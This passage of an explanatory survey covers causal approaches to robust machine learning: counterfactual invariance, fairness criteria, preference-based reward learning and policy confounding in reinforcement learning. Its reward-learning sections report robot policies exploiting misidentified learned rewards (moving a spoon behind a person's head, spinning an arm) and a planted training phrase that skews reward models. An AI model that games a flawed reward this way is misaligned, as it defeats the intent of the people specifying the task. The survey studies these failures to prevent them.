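- The text causes the label, there is confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the confounder's effect on the label simply adds to the effect of the Z-free part.

The anti-causal case has a short proof. By Bayes' rule, the best prediction from the Z-free part depends only on how often each label occurs and how that part is distributed given the label, and neither changes between compatible domains. In the movie example, the invariant predictor estimates the probability of a favorable review as 0.8 or 0.2, and its average squared error is 0.16 in every such domain. A predictor that also makes the best use of genre has an error of 0.143 in training, but its error rises to 0.235 in a domain where genre and opinion match 80 percent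 of the time.

The third condition excludes interactions between the confounder and the text. Suppose book buyers reward good writing with helpful votes but shoe buyers don't. The relation between writing and votes then depends on the mix of customers, so we can't infer the relation in one mix from data on another.

The guarantee also assumes that the frequency of each label stays the same. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) shows that if the frequencies change in the anti-causal case, the predictor's error for each label stays the same, so the average error changes only because the labels are weighted differently. If favorable reviews rise from 50 to 75 percent, the average error can grow to at most 1.5 times its old value.

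The best invariant predictor may be less accurate than one that is not invariant. Veitch and colleagues give an example where the whole text consists of one shared feature, which is 1 only if Y and Z are both 1. Setting Z to 0 always sets this feature to 0, so an invariant predictor has to ignore it and give a constant answer. With balanced labels, that answer is right half the time. But in every domain, the feature is 1 only when Y is 1. If Y and Z are both 1 in 15 percent of cases, a predictor that outputs the feature is right in 65 percent of cases, and it can never do worse than the constant.

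Theorem 4.4 gives conditions under which the invariant predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error across all compatible domains. In addition to the conditions of Theorem 4.2, the association must be purely spurious, the shared part must add no information about Y once Z and the Z-free part are known, and the data must have overlap, meaning that each value of Z occurs with more than one label. A predictor that does better by using Z in one domain will do worse in another where selection favors the cases it got wrong. Without overlap, no selection rule could produce that other domain. The conditional penalty also needs overlap, because it compares groups that share a label but differ in Z.

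The marginal penalty can also discard useful information when the Z-free part happens to correlate with Z. If careful writers tended to be more positive, writing quality and sentiment would be correlated even though neither influences the other. The penalty would then discourage the network from using writing quality. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their approach.

### Independence without invariance

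A penalty of zero doesn't show that a predictor is counterfactually invariant. The penalties compare groups of texts, while invariance concerns what would happen to each text. Fawkes and Evans show how large the gap can be by sorting cases according to how they would respond to each value of Z. Applied to the favorable movie reviews, where the predictor outputs 1 for 80 percent of each genre, this gives four kinds of review. The table shows the two extremes that fit the data:

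| How the output responds to genre | No flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 80% | 60% |
| Always 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 1 only for comedies | 0% | 20% |
| 1 only for other movies | 0% | 20% |

In both columns, the predictor outputs 1 for 80 percent of comedies and 80 percent of other movies. The range is the same for unfavorable reviews. A predictor that is right 80 percent of the time and has a conditional penalty of zero might therefore change its answer for up to 40 percent of reviews if only the genre changed.

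This limit comes from the 80 percent rate, not from independence. If the output is 1 half the time for each value of Z, anything from 0 to 100 percent of the outputs could flip when Z changes. At the extreme, if the output is Z ⊕ N, where N is a fair hidden bit, it is independent of Z, but every change to Z flips it. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences limits how often the output flips. They also prove that among finite-valued models satisfying the required independences, the invariant ones have measure zero.

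They also show that in almost all such models, the only invariant functions are those whose inputs Z doesn't influence, even indirectly. If Z influences every input, only a constant function is invariant. Models with exact rules can be exceptions, as with the causal hierarchy theorem. In the synthetic Amazon reviews, for example, Z influences the common words, but a network that ignored the suffixes could still use those words and be perfectly invariant.

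The matching penalty reduced flips and sensitivity in the experiments, which suggests that real networks often come much closer to invariance than the worst case. This evidence comes from changing the inputs, which is the only way to tell the two columns of the table apart. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) also changes inputs, to measure counterfactual invariance in an already trained model. It distinguishes the strict definition from a weaker, *distributional* one, which requires only that the overall distribution of outcomes stay the same when Z changes. The output Z ⊕ N meets the weaker definition, unless the comparison also takes the original output into account.

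### Fairness

If Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction if the attribute had been different. *Demographic parity* requires the prediction to be independent of Z, and *equalized odds* requires it to be independent of Z given the label. These two criteria usually conflict, and Theorem 3.2 shows which one counterfactual fairness implies for a given causal graph.

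*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) goes further and proves that, for purely spurious associations, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group fairness criterion that depends on the causal structure. Suppose that race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one. A predictor of reoffending is then counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity. If the label and the protected attribute both affect who enters the dataset, the equivalent criterion is equalized odds. If the input features and the protected attribute affect who enters, the criterion is *calibration*, meaning that people with the same prediction have the same outcomes in each group.

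These equivalences assume faithfulness, which excludes exact cancellations like the one in Z ⊕ N, so they don't contradict Fawkes and Evans. That assumption is harder to defend for a network trained with a penalty than for a natural system, because training rewards any way of removing the correlation, including cancellation. Anthis and Veitch also acknowledge that the counterfactual is ambiguous, which no statistical test resolves. If a defendant had been of a different race, it is unclear whether his parents, neighborhood and schooling would have been different too.

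### When the direction is unknown or mixed

Engineers who don't know which attribute to worry about may still have data from several environments. Wang and Veitch show that the right constraint again depends on the causal structure. For a representation φ of the input and an environment label E, an invariant representation satisfies one of three conditions:

| Structure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Label causes input | φ is independent of E given Y |
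| Input causes label, and the confounder also affects the label directly | φ is independent of E |
| Invariant part contains exactly the label's direct causes | Y is independent of E given φ |

Invariant causal prediction tests the last condition, and invariant risk minimization relaxes it. Enforcing the wrong condition may increase a network's dependence on the misleading factors. Wang and Veitch also prove that training on every possible counterfactual version of each input would work for all three structures, although this is rarely feasible. Training on generated counterfactuals can still require knowing the causal direction. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) describes a training method that edits one variable in an image. If the edited variable is an effect, the prediction of its cause should stay the same, but if it is a cause, the prediction of its effect should change.

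A dataset may also have several misleading attributes that call for different constraints. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence constraint is valid for every way in which an attribute can relate to the label. Their method asks the user how each recorded attribute relates to the label and then applies a separate constraint to each. In one test, a network had to recognize toys in photographs where the lighting depended on the type of toy. Different environments also contained different toys, so the right constraint held both the label and the environment fixed:

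| What the lighting constraint held fixed | Accuracy in a new environment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.7% |
| Environment | 76.2% |
| Label | 79.7% |
| Label and environment | 85.4% |

Kaur and colleagues also show when the data are enough to identify the relationship. Suppose that all the misleading attributes are recorded, that those correlated with the label all relate to it in the same way, and that the causes of the label are equally common in every environment. If the label is then independent of the environment given the attributes, the correlation comes from selection. If it isn't, but the input is independent of the environment given the attributes and the label, the label causes the attributes. Otherwise there is a confounder. When the causes of the label vary between environments, as they did with the toys, the data aren't enough, and someone has to know how they arose.

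Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to choose the right penalty without being told the causal structure. Their method extends the one in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025), which handles only the anti-causal case. During training, it measures how badly the current representation violates each of Wang and Veitch's three conditions and gives the most weight to the condition with the smallest violation. A constant representation would satisfy all three, so the method relies on the prediction loss to rule that out. The idea is that a network can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, while the wrong ones reduce accuracy. In the movie example, the predictor can likewise reach 80 percent accuracy under the conditional constraint but only 70 percent under the marginal one.

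With 5,000 simulated examples from three environments, the method chose the right structure at least 95 percent of the time. On data generated from published causal networks, it did so in 75 to 95 percent of runs. It was least reliable when the competing conditions were hardest to tell apart.

The results on images are harder to interpret. On a version of the colored digits from the previous section, the method chose the anti-causal structure in 92 percent of runs. Its accuracy on the test images was 45.2 percent, which is better than the 27.2 percent from ordinary training but still worse than guessing between the two classes. Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty's weight by accuracy in the test environment, which engineers wouldn't have in advance. Enforcing the right condition was not enough by itself. CIRCE, a conditional penalty from *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation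 Learning* (2022) that takes relatively little compute, enforces the anti-causal condition from the start but reached only 10.3 percent, about what a network would get by following the color. Kaur and colleagues reached 70.4 percent on their version of this task, where 75 percent is the best possible, but their method used the color of each training image. Recording the misleading attribute may therefore matter as much as choosing the right constraint.

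Behnam and Wang tested their method on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. It chose different causal structures depending on which style they left out of training. Statistical tests rejected all three conditions each time, so the method could only choose the closest fit. It still had the highest average accuracy, at 64.3 percent compared with 62.2 percent for ordinary training. This advantage disappeared in a test on photographs when they retrained the whole image network instead of only its last layers.

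For mixed cases, they propose choosing a condition separately for each feature. A hospital's records might include symptoms that the disease causes alongside biomarkers that share a genetic cause with it, so any single condition would be wrong for one of the two groups. The number of examples this requires grows in proportion to the number of features. They also simulated data in which X and Y influence each other equally, so none of the three structures is correct. The method split most of its weight evenly between two conditions and reached 73.9 percent accuracy in a new environment, compared with 61.2 percent for ordinary training.

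Researchers have started to apply these ideas to language model responses, where invariance can't mean identical wording. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) instead requires similar task-relevant behavior when only the demographic information in a prompt changes, and argues that standard reward models don't enforce this.

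## Can a reward function be recovered from preference comparisons?

Reward learning often starts from people's choices between two recordings of a robot or two answers to a question. Most methods for turning these choices into a reward function use the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability of choosing B over A depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(B) − r(A))

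The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, people choose B half the time. If B's reward is one point higher, they choose it 73 percent of the time, and if two points higher, 88 percent. Conversely, an 88 percent preference for B implies a reward difference of ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Training adjusts a network's rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a robot recording, *r* is the sum of the rewards at every step.

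Comparisons can't determine the absolute level of a reward. If we added 10 points to the reward for every answer to a question, the choices between those answers would stay the same. This ambiguity doesn't affect which answer to that question is best.

Other ambiguities matter more. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) draw a causal graph of preference data. Some features of a recording cause the reward, which influences the annotator's choice. Nuisance features have no effect on the reward but may correlate with its causes, either because they share a common cause or because of how the recordings were collected. The learner's inputs may leave out some causes of the reward, and the annotator's noise and biases also affect the choices.

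### Accurate comparisons, failed tasks

Tien and colleagues tested reward learning on simulated robots whose true reward they knew. They took a trained expert and replaced between 0 and 100 percent of its actions with random ones, which gave 324 recordings of varying quality. A program then used the true reward to choose the better recording in every pair, for a total of 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 comparisons. After fitting a reward network to these choices, the researchers trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

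| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm's tip to a target) | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding (bring food to a person's mouth) | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching (scratch a spot on a person's arm) | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Reinforcement learning did not cause the failures, because it found policies that scored well on the learned reward. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 on the learned reward and −27 on the true reward. The policy trained on the true reward scored 124 and 129, respectively.

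In Feeding, the robot should minimize the distance between the spoon and the mouth. But the spoon approaches from the front in nearly all the recordings, so the network learned to use the *signed* difference in position. A simplified version with one coordinate shows what goes wrong:

| Spoon position | True reward (minus the distance) | Learned reward (minus the signed difference) |
|---|---|---|
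| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

The two rewards agree on every comparison among the first three rows. If only one test comparison in 40 involved a spoon behind the mouth, the signed rule would be right at least 97.5 percent of the time. But a policy trained on it would get the highest reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, where few recordings were available to correct the error.

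Removing nuisance features doesn't fix this problem, because the position difference is a true cause of the reward. Removing them did help in Reacher, where the robot had learned to fold its arm and spin. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the recordings, so the arm could earn a very high learned reward by spinning much faster than in any recording. Performance improved almost linearly as the researchers removed nuisance features such as joint speed from the reward network's inputs.

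One reward network can fit the recordings better than another but fit worse elsewhere. Tien and colleagues measured how far two reward networks were from the true reward, with 0 meaning equivalent. The larger network was closer on the recordings (0.210 compared with 0.233) but further away on the states that the trained policies reached (0.707 compared with 0.598).

Leaving causes out of the reward network's input can do as much damage. In one version of Feeding, training on the learned reward produced a 97.3 percent success rate. Hiding information about the food from the reward network reduced success to 4 percent, with the robot bringing the spoon to the mouth but spilling the food. A policy with the same restricted view still succeeded 99 percent of the time when trained on the true reward. The reward network therefore needed the hidden information to explain the choices, even though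 the policy could succeed without it.

More comparisons helped in some tasks. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate in Feeding from 5.7 to 60.3 percent, but the rate in Itch Scratching never exceeded 1.3 percent. Even the largest set came from only 324 recordings, so it contained much less variety than one might expect from the number of comparisons.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) try to choose more informative comparisons from a fixed set of recordings. In one of their grid games, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. If the agent usually walks straight to the goal and stops, still water predicts success, and a network may learn to reward stopping anywhere. Their method picks the recording whose rank would most reduce the network's uncertainty,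 and a person then places it in a ranked list. If the list has 63 recordings and no ties, six comparisons are enough to place a new one, and its position implies a preference between it and each of the 63.

In a version of the game with lava, the method's average true return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. In a game about walking to a particular door, both methods did poorly. Chen and colleagues ran each method only five times per game and describe the statistical evidence for improvement as not particularly strong. Like active sampling, the method needs some recordings that separate the true goal from the misleading feature.

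### When do comparisons identify a reward?

Language models raise the same problem, with length and style as the usual spurious features. People may prefer the more accurate answer, but if accurate answers also tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to favor length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give three conditions that are sufficient to identify the difference in reward between any two answers to a question:

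- **Consistency:** The recorded choice is the one the person would make if someone assigned them that question and those answers.
- **No hidden confounding:** The question and answers a person sees are unrelated to how they would judge them.
- **Positivity:** The data have overlap across all combinations of a question and two answers.

Under these conditions, the observed choice frequencies match those we would get by assigning comparisons at random, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts them into reward differences. But positivity is unrealistic for text, because a dataset can contain only a tiny fraction of possible answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that the reward depends on the text only through a limited set of features, such as truthfulness and tone. Positivity then requires only that every combination of *features* has some chance of appearing.

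Suppose a correct answer earns *a* points and a long one earns *b*, and that in the data every correct answer is long and every incorrect one is short. If people choose the correct answer 88 percent of the time, the data show only that *a* + *b* = 2. Three of the many rewards that fit are:

| Comparison | Only correctness counts (*a* = 2, *b* = 0) | Both count (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | Only length counts (*a* = 0, *b* = 2) |
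|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long beats incorrect and short | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Correct and long beats incorrect and long | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Correct and long beats correct and short | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Correct and short beats incorrect and long | 88% | 50% | 12% |

Only the first kind of comparison is in the data. Any of the other three would identify the reward.

Strong correlations between features make a reward harder to learn even when every combination of features appears in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated choices from a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. When the two had a correlation of 0.9 in training, the reward model correctly predicted 67.6 percent of new choices from the same distribution, but only 57.8 percent of choices from data where the correlation was negative. A model trained on uncorrelated data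 predicted 64.5 percent of those negatively correlated choices. The correlation in the full dataset they drew on was 0.63. Unlimited data would identify the reward in this experiment, so the loss in accuracy comes from having too few examples in which truthfulness and instruction-following diverge.

A separate problem, hidden confounding, arises when people judge answers to their own questions. Suppose medical experts choose the answer with more jargon 80 percent of the time and other users choose it 20 percent of the time. If experts write 90 percent of the technical questions, the answer with more jargon wins 74 percent of those comparisons. If equal numbers of experts and other users judged the same questions, it would win 50 percent.

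Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on a dataset in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each on their own kind of prompt. They used a version with added synthetic labels so that they could test each goal on both kinds of prompt. When each goal appeared only with its own kind of prompt in training, all three models they tried were right less than 55 percent of the time on mismatched cases, even though they were told which goal to apply. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatched examples. Training the network to discard clues about the prompt type also helped, but mostly when the data included some mismatched examples.

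### Editing text to fill the gaps

One way to get the missing combinations is to make them. In *counterfactual data augmentation*, someone edits an example so that its correct label changes but as little else as possible does. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to turn positive movie reviews into negative ones and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. A review of a horror movie would then appear in both a positive and a negative version, so the genre would no longer predict the opinion. A small neural network gave these results:

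| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The combined training set was twice as large as either part, and the edited test reviews came from the same editing process as the edited training reviews. Huang, Liu and Bowman's *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) made a stricter comparison using sentence pairs like those in MNLI, training one network on 8,300 examples that included human edits and another on 8,300 ordinary examples. The network trained on edited data did no better on pairs from other sources. On a test that added an irrelevant negation to every pair, it did worse than the network trained on ordinary data, and even worse than one trained on just the 1,700 examples the editors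 had started from. The edited set was also less varied, with about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why editing can backfire. Suppose a picture shows two children eating pizza, and an editor makes the sentence "The two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both labels, so it looks irrelevant, although changing it to "three" would also have made the sentence false. Editing only some of the true causes can therefore teach a network to ignore the rest. Joshi and He prove that, in a simple linear model, this can produce a larger error than using no edits.

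The same pattern appeared in real data. A network trained on edits that inserted words was right on 79.3 percent of new edits of that kind, but on 67.8 percent of edits that replaced individual words. A network trained on the same number of ordinary examples was right on 75.2 percent of the replacement edits. Training on more kinds of edits improved accuracy on text from other sources.

### Crome: better answers and ties

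*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that uses a language model to create new comparisons for reward models. The language model first lists the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the better version becomes the preferred answer in a new comparison. In the example with correct and long answers, this could supply a comparison between a correct long answer and an incorrect long one.

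Crome also adds ties to teach the reward model to ignore style. The main version takes two existing answers and pairs them with an unrelated question, because rewrites meant to change only the style may also change the content. For example, a long correct answer and a short incorrect one about chemistry are equally useless as answers to a question about cooking, so Crome labels them a tie. They still differ in length, so a reward model that favors length will wrongly score the longer one higher. Unlike the penalties for counterfactual invariance, this method doesn't require anyone to list the misleading features in advance.

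If Δ is the difference between two answers' rewards, training minimizes

−Σ log σ(Δ) over preferences − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] over ties.

In the first sum, Δ is the preferred answer's reward minus the other's. The loss for a tie is smallest when Δ is 0, where it equals 0.69. If length alone creates a difference of two points, the loss rises to 1.13.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds synthetic comparisons. The table gives accuracy for a 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly. RewardBench is a standard test covering chat, safety and reasoning, and reWordBench rewords or reformats such examples without changing their meaning.

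| Method | New comparisons from the training source | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Someone looking only at the first column would have had no reason to choose Crome, much as test accuracy did not show that the robots' rewards were wrong. Most of the gain on RewardBench came from safety and reasoning. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, Crome's overall advantage over RRM shrank to 2 points, and Crome scored lower than RRM on the difficult chat questions.

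The ties contributed to these results, since every version with them did better than one that used only the improved and worsened answers. But the ties include style differences only in irrelevant answers, so a flexible network could learn to ignore length there and still reward it in relevant answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also point out that length may matter legitimately, because a summary should usually be more concise than a story.

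For an idealized case with yes-or-no attributes and perfect edits, a theorem in Crome implies that the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The theorem assumes that changing a true cause never changes a spurious attribute. In practice, making an answer clearer may also make it longer, which is one of the situations the ties are meant to handle.

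### CausalRM: separating features inside the network

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, modify the reward model and leave the comparisons unchanged. Their method, CausalRM, splits the network's internal representation of an answer into two parts. Only the first, which they call causal, feeds into the reward, and a penalty limits how much information this part can hold. They train a second small network to predict people's choices from the other part, and train the representation to make that prediction fail. A decoder must also be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together, which prevents the method from discarding information.

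| Average accuracy on comparisons | Ordinary reward model | Best other method | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, familiar sources | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Math, new sources | 83.0% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, familiar sources | 70.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue, new sources | 59.7% | 60.7% | 62.3% |

CausalRM was not the best on every test, but the language model trained on its rewards with reinforcement learning solved 89.6 percent of math problems from new sources. Language models trained the same way solved 83.1 percent with the ordinary reward model and 88.5 percent with the best alternative.

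The first part is not necessarily causal, despite its name. CausalRM trains it to predict choices and trains the other part not to. If length predicts choices, this pushes length into the first part along with correctness. In the example where correct answers are always long, CausalRM would have no more information than an ordinary reward model about which of the two matters.

CausalRM's results still need explaining, as a test with a planted phrase shows. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the preferred answers in training and 20 percent of the rejected ones. When only one of two answers has the phrase, the odds that people preferred that answer are multiplied by (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 16. The most accurate predictor for the training data would therefore use the phrase. In the test data, preferred and rejected answers were equally likely to have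 it. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy on familiar sources fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM.

Limiting the information in the representation may account for much of this robustness, since InfoRM, an earlier method that has such a limit but doesn't split the representation, lost only 4 points. But InfoRM did very badly in the math experiments, where the language model trained on its reward solved only 49.9 percent of problems from new sources. So although the limit can remove a misleading phrase from the representation, it doesn't guarantee a reward that is safe to optimize.

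### When a rewrite changes too much

Crome relies on a language model to change one attribute at a time, and Srivastava and colleagues list imperfect rewrites among its limitations. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measured how misleading such rewrites can be when estimating how much an attribute of an answer affects an existing reward model's score. Comparing answers with and without the attribute mixes its effect with the effects of whatever correlates with it. Rewriting an answer to change the attribute is better, but GPT-4o also fixed typos without being asked.

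Their solution is to rewrite each answer twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. They compare the two rewrites with each other and ignore the original. In one test, they added typos only to movie reviews that started with a vowel, which should have almost no effect on the score by itself. One review gave these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel? | Typos? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
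| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, 0. Across many reviews, the estimate from single rewrites became more biased as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the one from double rewrites stayed near zero. Double rewriting also gave much smaller estimates of how strongly several leading reward models favor longer responses, which suggests that simpler measurements had exaggerated this bias.

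Crome compares original answers with versions that have been rewritten once. If the rewriter always tidies the text, the improved answers are also tidier than the originals they beat, which teaches the reward model to favor tidiness. The worsened answers are tidier too, but they lose to the originals, which teaches the opposite, so the two effects partly cancel if there are similar numbers of each. The pairs that Crome labels as ties also help, because some pair an original with its rewrite under an unrelated question. Training on pairs in which both answers are rewrites would be a more direct remedy.

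Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives unbiased estimates under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effects of the other attributes. Fixing typos in both directions meets the first assumption. But a rewriter may add detail when making an answer more helpful and remove it when making one less helpful, and double rewriting would then count the effect of detail as part of the effect of helpfulness. Whether that is a mistake depends on what "helpful" was supposed to mean, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the instruction partly determines which attribute they measure.

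## How does a reinforcement learner's own policy create spurious correlations?

A reinforcement learner collects its own data by acting, and each action is an intervention, which partly protects it from causal confusion. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) proves that if a learner observes everything that influences the actions in its data, then the rewards that follow an action have the same distribution as if someone had set that action from outside.

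This rules out the hidden confounders that can mislead someone who learns from another person's records. If injured hockey players rarely shoot, a coach who can't see injuries may overestimate how often a shot would succeed, but a player who learns from their own games knows when they are injured.

The guarantee covers the action but not the situation in which the learner takes it, which depends on what the learner did earlier. Once a learner settles on a policy, it visits few situations and reaches each in much the same way, so its data may no longer show which features of a situation matter.

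### The Frozen T-Maze

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this problem *policy confounding*. In the paper's main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and walks to one of two goals at the far end. It earns 1 point at the goal that matches the signal and loses 1 point at the other. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, although it can remember past observations.

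Suppose the agent takes an upper route to the green goal and a lower route to the purple one. In 1,000 episodes with equally common signals, its data would look like this:

| How the agent chooses its route | Green, upper | Green, lower | Purple, upper | Purple, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| By the signal, with 10% random choices | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| Always by the signal | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

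In the last row, the agent's location reveals the signal, so the agent can forget the signal after its first move and still earn full reward. P(green | upper) is 1, but if someone placed the agent on the upper route without looking at the signal, P(green | do(upper)) would be 1/2. The maze allows all four combinations of signal and route, but the agent's policy produces only two of them. In the coin game, the lack of overlap came from the generator, which never separated the coin from the wall.

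In the causal graph, the signal indicates which goal gives the reward and also influences the agent's route. The policy creates the second link, since the signal would not influence the route of an agent that moved at random. This is why Suau and colleagues describe the policy as a confounder.

A test for the problem adds ice to the middle of the maze, so that the agent slides from the upper cells to the lower ones or vice versa. An agent that relies on its location then walks to the wrong goal, even though it could have reached the same cells in the original maze.

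### Conditioning on a representation and setting it

Let *s* be the full state, which here includes everything the agent has observed so far. A *state representation* Φ(*s*) keeps some of those variables and drops the rest. It is *Markov* if the variables it keeps predict the reward and the next representation as well as the full state does, for every state and action:

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

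A representation is *π-Markov* if these equations hold for the states that the policy π visits and the actions it takes there. In the T-Maze, the signal and the location together are Markov. The location alone is π-Markov after the first move, for the policy in the last row of the table.

The policy *confounds* a representation if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same difference appears in the predictions of the next representation. The left side considers only states that the policy visits, while the right side considers every state with the same values of the variables in Φ. At the green goal, for example, the location alone predicts a reward of +1 under the usual policy. If someone sets the location, the reward may be +1 or −1.

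Suau and colleagues' Theorem 1 compares a π-Markov representation with a *minimal* one, a Markov representation that would stop being Markov if it lost any variable. If the π-Markov representation uses only some of the minimal one's variables, the policy confounds it. Suppose instead that conditioning on the smaller representation always gave the same predictions as setting its variables. Those predictions would then hold in every state, including the ones the policy never visits. The smaller representation would therefore be Markov, which contradicts the definition of minimal.

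The theorem doesn't imply that a network will learn the smaller representation, or that doing so will cause harm. It also applies when the policy is to never move, in which case the agent needs no information to predict its rewards. Suau and colleagues don't establish how often policy confounding occurs in realistic tasks, but they cite earlier evidence that game-playing agents used background clouds or the game's timer as cues. If an agent always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, it can infer its location from the time. Policy confounding can therefore also make an agent rely on a variable it never needed.

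### Experiments in three mazes

Suau and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, PPO and DQN, in the T-Maze and two other small mazes, using ten random seeds. PPO updates its policy using only recent runs of that policy. DQN learns from a *replay buffer*, which also stores experience from older policies.

In *Key2Door*, the agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other, but it can't see whether it has the key. Training episodes start near the key, so an agent with a settled policy always has the key by the third cell. The altered version starts the agent near the door without the key. In *Diversion*, the agent sees the full state, which is its row and column. Its usual route stays in the top row, but a sign in the altered version forces it into the bottom row.

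In all three mazes, PPO's performance in the altered version improved at first, then declined once the agent had settled on a route. DQN with a buffer of 100,000 experiences still performed optimally in both versions long after it had converged. With a buffer of only 10,000, its performance in the altered T-Maze declined too.

The DQN agents stopped exploring after 20,000 steps, and a full buffer discards its oldest contents first. The small buffer would therefore have lost all its exploratory experience by step 30,000, while the large one would have kept some until step 120,000. If training continues long enough, a large buffer may only delay the problem.

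Suau and colleagues also checked whether the PPO agents were ignoring the signal. They switched only the signal's color in the agent's stored observations and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced the agent's choices in the upper right of the maze, near the goals. By 100,000 steps this influence had disappeared, while the signal's influence at the start had grown. An agent that stored a separate value for each state would be less vulnerable to this loss, because its entries for unvisited states would stay the same, whereas a network uses the same weights for many states.

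A stable reward can hide this kind of loss. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, trained agents to remember which of two equally common cues they had seen, then continued training with one cue appearing 98 percent of the time. The cue's influence on the agents' actions shrank while reward on the new mix stayed stable, and it shrank before performance fell on a mix where the other cue was common. The environment caused this imbalance, not the agents' policy, but measuring a cue's influence on actions could also give early warning of policy confounding.

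### Exploration

DQN handled the altered T-Maze even with the small buffer when Suau and colleagues kept 10 percent of its actions random. For PPO, they replaced 20 percent of the agent's actions with random ones, which prevented the decline in the T-Maze and helped in Diversion but didn't solve the problem in Key2Door.

Key2Door is harder because random moves rarely take the agent to the door without the key. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) calculates how rarely this happens in a similar corridor where the agent can only move left or right. If the agent makes the best move half the time, it lacks the key on 17 percent of its visits to the cell next to the door. If it makes the best move 90 percent of the time, as it would if 20 percent of its actions were random, it lacks the key on roughly one visit in 1,000 or fewer.

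More noise would produce more of these visits, but too much noise changes which policy is best, and random actions may be dangerous outside a simulator. Noise can also make a task harder to observe. For example, researchers often add "sticky" actions to Atari games, so the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. Pan and Schölkopf (2026) point out in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the outcome then depends on an earlier action that the current screen may not show.

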